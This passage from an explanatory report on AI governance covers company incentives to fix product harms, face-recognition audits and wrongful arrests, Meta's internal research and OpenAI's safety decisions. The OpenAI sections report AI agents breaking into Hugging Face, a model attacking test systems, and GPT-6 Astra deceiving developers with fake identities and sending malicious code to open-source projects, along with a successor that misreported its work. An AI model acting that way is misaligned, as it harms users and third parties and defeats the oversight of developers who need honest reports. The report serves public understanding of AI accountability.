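However, an FTC investigation is not an audit of a company's safety. The agency can act only against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may be able to punish a company that misled customers about a safeguard but not one that disclosed a serious danger. State laws could make the FTC's work easier, because it can compare the claims in every published framework with internal documents. The public may learn little unless the agency brings or settles a case. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes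 to how it designs its models.

### Cost, capture and conflicting rules

Opponents of these laws object first to the burden. According to Wilson Sonsini's analysis of the Illinois law, the Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation and wants to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". The direct cost of an audit is modest for the companies covered. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Delays and demands on scarce safety staff could cost much more, but nobody has measured either.

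Exempting smaller companies keeps costs down, but a small developer with a dangerous model may escape the heaviest duties. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. To address this, SB 53 requires the state to review the law's definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to make any changes.

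A second objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, and withstand a 90-day wait, more easily than a new rival can. A wait that applied to everyone could also help the leaders keep their advantage.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Critics objected that Anthropic's October bill would restrict governments too much, almost the opposite of the charge against the November plan. In either case, the motive matters less than the details. Legislators can check whether a proposal exempts small companies, who appoints the auditors and whether the government sees their full findings.

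The third complaint is that developers will face a different law in every state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call these laws a patchwork and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. So far the differences are mostly manageable. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can largely satisfy all three states. DLA Piper sees the laws as an emerging national standard. The complaint will be stronger if New York's new office writes its own detailed rules or other states require different kinds of audit.

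All three states also allow for federal rules. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois's version is broader, but harder to satisfy because the federal standard must also require comparable risk assessments and independent audits. The firm thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two. If Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits itself, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place in 2028.

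## Why companies act on some findings and ignore others

A company often learns of a fault in its product before any regulator does, and it can fix the fault without waiting for an order. Whether it does depends largely on how much the fault harms the company, and the fault may harm other people much more.

### What a fix is worth to the company

A company that cares only about money fixes a problem when:

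expected loss avoided > cost of the fix

The expected loss from ignoring a finding includes fines, lawsuits, lost customers and reputational damage, each multiplied by its probability. The cost of acting on it includes engineering, delay, and any sales or use lost because the safer product is slower or less appealing. The deterrence condition for obeying a law is a special case in which the only loss is a penalty.

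Suppose a company sells tenant-screening software to landlords (the figures here are invented). The software sometimes confuses applicants with people of the same name who have criminal records. Each year 2,000 people are refused a home because of this, which costs them $1,500 each on average, so the total harm is $3 million a year.

The fix would cost the company $1.2 million a year: $500,000 for staff to check uncertain matches, $300,000 for delays to other work, and $400,000 in lost profit from landlords who leave because each check takes a day longer. Landlords rarely notice the mistakes because another applicant takes the home, so the company expects the fix to prevent only $100,000 in lost business.

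| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Does the fix pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits or publicity | $100,000 | No |
| A 20% chance of having to pay for all the harm | $700,000 | No |
| A 50% chance of having to pay for all the harm | $1.6 million | Yes |
| News coverage that creates a 30% chance of losing customers worth $5 million | $1.6 million | Yes |

The fix is worth $3 million to applicants, but without lawsuits or publicity it would leave the company $1.1 million worse off. Liability alone would change the decision only if the company expected to pay for at least about 37% of the harm. That share is hard to reach when most applicants never learn why a landlord turned them down.

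Competitors can raise the cost of a fix further. If rivals don't slow down their own checks, more landlords will switch to them. Suppose this raises the lost profit from $400,000 to $1.4 million. The fix then costs $2.2 million, and neither the 50% chance of liability nor the news coverage is enough to justify it. A rule that covered every company would remove much of this extra cost because landlords would have no faster option. A company can therefore sincerely support a law requiring a fix that it won't make on its own.

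Delay can also make lawsuits less of a deterrent. A case may take years, and the manager who decided against the fix may have left by then. Even if the company plans ahead, a $100 million payment seven years away has a present value of only about $51 million at a discount rate of 10% a year.

Modest criticism can be enough to make a company fix a problem when it gives up little by doing so. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photo to show in a preview, and users complained that it favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. This was a small sacrifice because Twitter could show the whole photo instead.

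### Companies named in public

The best evidence on how publicity affects companies comes from face analysis software. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photo. The audit used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

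Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
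| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, still had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

The comparison is good evidence that the audit at least sped up the fixes, although it was not a randomised trial. There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving, and the companies named in the audit may already have been working on new versions. But a general advance in the technology would not easily explain why Amazon, which had ample money and expertise, was so far behind.

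It also helped that anyone could compare the companies on one number, that the errors were embarrassing, and that better training data could reduce them without making the product slower or less useful. In the tenant-screening example, a fix would hurt the business much more, so it would take more public pressure to get one.

Publicity may also lead companies to fix only what outsiders measured, because a company that wants to avoid bad publicity has little reason to improve results that nobody publishes. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, found that the gaps between groups in Amazon's and Microsoft's software were smallest for gender classification. Both companies had released new versions after public audits of that task. Auditors had paid less attention to the same software's ability to estimate age or detect a face.

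### Wrongful arrests and better software

Gender Shades tested whether software could classify a face as male or female. Police use a different function, which compares a photo of a suspect with a database and returns the closest matches. Amazon made this distinction when it disputed the follow-up audit. It was right that an error rate for gender classification does not measure the accuracy of face matching, though bias in classification was a good reason to test matching too.

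Wrongful arrests continued even though the software that police use was also improving. In NIST's tests, the best algorithm in 2014 failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches, and the best one in 2018 failed in 0.2%.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. Police then showed a set of photos including his to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him. In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of carjacking. Software had again produced a match before the victim picked her photo.

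In both cases, the witness's choice was not independent confirmation of the software's match. The software had searched for people who resembled the offender, so a witness was especially likely to misidentify an innocent person it found. More accurate software could make this worse, because the innocent people it found would look more like the offender.

The size of the database also matters. Suppose software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A search of ten million photos will return about ten innocent people. If the software improves to make a tenth as many false matches, the search will still return about one innocent person, who may be the only match if the offender isn't in the database.

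Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police now need independent evidence to arrest someone matched by face recognition, even if a witness picks that person from a set of photos. The city also agreed to review past cases in which police used the software to obtain an arrest warrant.

Those rules do not bind other police departments. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches, and found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. Another case became widely known in March 2026. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition in a bank fraud investigation. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee when the crimes took place.

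The count leaves out an unknown number of wrongly accused people who never hear about the software, and it can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many searches police run. But the cases show how a company can fix the fault an audit found and leave much of the harm in place, because the developer was responsible for the software's error rate but the police decided to arrest people without other evidence.

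Publicity also led some companies to withdraw from the market. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Police could still buy from other companies, and neither IBM nor Amazon had supplied the software in Williams's case. When only the best-known companies respond to criticism, less visible competitors may take their customers.

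### What Meta's researchers found

Gender Shades came from outsiders, but companies also employ researchers to look for harm, and those researchers can see far more. Meta's researchers could survey users, run experiments and combine the results with records of what people did on its platforms. They could recommend changes, but product managers and executives decided whether to make them.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. A 2019 slide in the documents said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure counted only girls who said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

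Meta replied that the survey covered 12 problems, and that body image was the only one teenage girls more often said Instagram made worse than better. That was a fair objection to the headlines, and people's own accounts of what made them feel worse are weak evidence of cause. But these were poor reasons to leave a possible harm to so many girls uninvestigated.

In a 2020 internal project, Meta worked with the research company Nielsen to study the effect of Facebook on mental health by having people stop using it for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. Meta ended the project without publishing the results and says its method was flawed. The participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, which could have influenced their answers. If Meta wanted to know whether Facebook caused these effects,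 it could have run a better study.

According to other court documents, senior staff at Meta wanted to ban image filters that imitated cosmetic surgery because they feared the effect on girls. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had the final say and rejected the ban in 2020. He said that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful.

Disclosure has since become expensive for Meta, which lost jury verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles on consecutive days in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In the Los Angeles case, a young woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

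The verdict against Meta and Google was for $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put Meta's August settlement with the states at $17 billion, slightly below Meta's own figure. In late October, Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta had also settled with another teenage plaintiff in the middle of her trial.

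Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so a $6 million verdict is trivial to it. The verdict mattered because thousands of similar claims were pending. If 1,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $6 billion. Even the settlement with the states, at about $1.8 billion a year for ten years, is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The limits on teenagers' use may cost Meta more than the payments.

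Other companies could learn from these cases to act on internal research before a court sees it, or to do less research so that they have less to disclose. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told the US Senate that, after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had restricted or suppressed research into harm to children who use virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved many studies of young people's safety.

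The law can make ignorance less attractive by punishing companies for failing to test, not only for ignoring what they find. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, treated Rite Aid's failure to check its face recognition as part of the offence.

### The safety team OpenAI closed

A safety team at an AI developer can examine models before the public can use them, but the team needs computing power to study them and someone senior who is willing to delay a product because of what it finds.

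In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team, moved its remaining members into other research groups, and said the move would integrate safety more deeply into its work.

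That argument has some merit, because researchers who work alongside product teams may notice problems sooner and get fixes adopted more easily. But they may also report to managers with release dates to meet. The closure of the Superalignment team showed that OpenAI could publicly promise resources, fall short, and face only criticism. It did not remove a check on any particular release, because the team mainly did long-term research.

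Staff who left also had reason to keep quiet. Shortly after the resignations, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms. Until then, the people best placed to say whether the company was keeping its safety promises could have lost much of their savings by doing so.

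### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on both counts.

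No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to scrap Astra 6.1, and the decision had downsides for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson is unconvinced that OpenAI was seeking publicity by making its models sound powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to safety news.

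The decision is a counterexample to the claim that companies act on safety findings only when someone forces them to, but it is also consistent with the cost-benefit calculation. The fault would have affected paying customers first, and they need an agent to stay within its task and report honestly on its work. Unlike rejected job applicants, those customers can switch to another supplier.

OpenAI also had more to lose from a failure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because another incident so soon could have brought more investigations and stricter laws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks after the break-in, and held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. It restarted one large run on August 28.

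OpenAI had also given its internal tests more authority. When it released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it said that a model now had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. A test that can block a model is much stronger than a report that managers may ignore, and this one applies before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But OpenAI writes the test, sets the passing mark and can change both.

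OpenAI's tests can also miss problems that others find. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On the day OpenAI shelved the successor, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from other simulations. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The two sets of results are compatible because the scenarios differed. Together they show that a company can get a perfect result on a demanding test and still release a model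 with a serious fault.

Jackson concludes that OpenAI made the right decision but should not be the one to make it. Its rivals might not show the same restraint, and a delay at one company gives the others an opportunity. The tenant-screening company faces the same problem when its competitors don't pay for a fix. One good decision under intense scrutiny is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it were losing customers and the public had lost interest.

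### Ways to change the calculation

Liability addresses the central problem most directly by making the company pay for harm to outsiders. It works poorly when victims don't know what harmed them, can't prove it, or have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Group claims let victims share the cost of suing, and fixed damages spare them from proving how much they lost. American law on credit reports and similar checks, for example, allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. In the tenant-screening example, $1,000 for each of the 2,000 applicants would come to $2 million a year.

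Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Courts act after the harm has happened. Rules that apply before release are therefore a better fit for the worst risks from frontier models.

Insurance can make a company pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. Suppose the tenant-screening company faces a 50% chance of having to pay for all the harm, or $1.5 million a year on average. If the fix removed that risk, an insurer could charge up to $1.5 million less a year, which would more than cover the cost of the fix. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company had made the fix, it would have to charge the same price either way, and insurance would weaken the company's incentive to make the fix because the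 company would no longer bear the loss.

Insurers have little data for pricing the risks of AI, and some prefer to avoid them. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves the policyholder with the whole risk, which may make a large firm more cautious, but a small firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation. Insurers also have no reason to price harm for which nobody can sue.

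A large customer can act without a new law by setting conditions on what it buys. A police department could require error rates for each demographic group, permission for outside tests, and notice of every change to the software. If public housing agencies provided $2 million of the tenant-screening company's profit and refused to renew their contracts without a fix, the company would make one. This only works if the customer cares about the people affected. Public bodies have more reason to care than a private landlord because they answer to voters, but they can also contribute to the harm, as the wrongful arrests show.

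Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a hidden finding gets out. Haugen's documents gave lawyers and regulators a starting point that no outside test of Instagram could have provided. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers, but its focus on catastrophic risks would exclude much of what Haugen disclosed. Protection also does little if employees must first show that their employer broke the law, since a company can legally ignore many serious dangers. A broader law would also have to protect real trade secrets, perhaps by letting employees take documents to a regulator but not publish them.

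Internal audit is a permanent function, common in banks and listed companies, that checks how an organisation manages its risks. It could tell the board about problems before the press reports them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that the head of internal audit reports to the board, not to the managers whose work is being examined. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but it doesn't specify who.

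Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels:

- Model-level audits check dangerous abilities and the model's own safeguards. They are the most direct but also the most expensive, and their results go out of date quickly.
- System-level audits check monitoring, access controls, security and the response to incidents. These change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work.
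- Governance-level audits check who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach them. They are the cheapest, and their results last longest.

They found little evidence that existing outside assessments covered the whole organisation, or the risks from using models internally before release. The Hugging Face incident involved both. In a system-level audit, auditors could have asked beforehand who was responsible for stopping a test after an alert like the one on June 27.

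Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between frontier developers' major model releases. At that rate, a yearly audit would miss about three releases between visits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, so the company could check a model's safeguards before each release and its own governance once a year.

An internal auditor is a first-party auditor, paid by the company. The board can receive a clear warning and decide that delay would cost too much, and the public may never find out. The Gujarat trial suggests that accurate information has the most effect when a severe penalty is likely. The same may be true inside a company, where directors would have a stronger reason to act on a documented danger if they could be personally liable for ignoring it.
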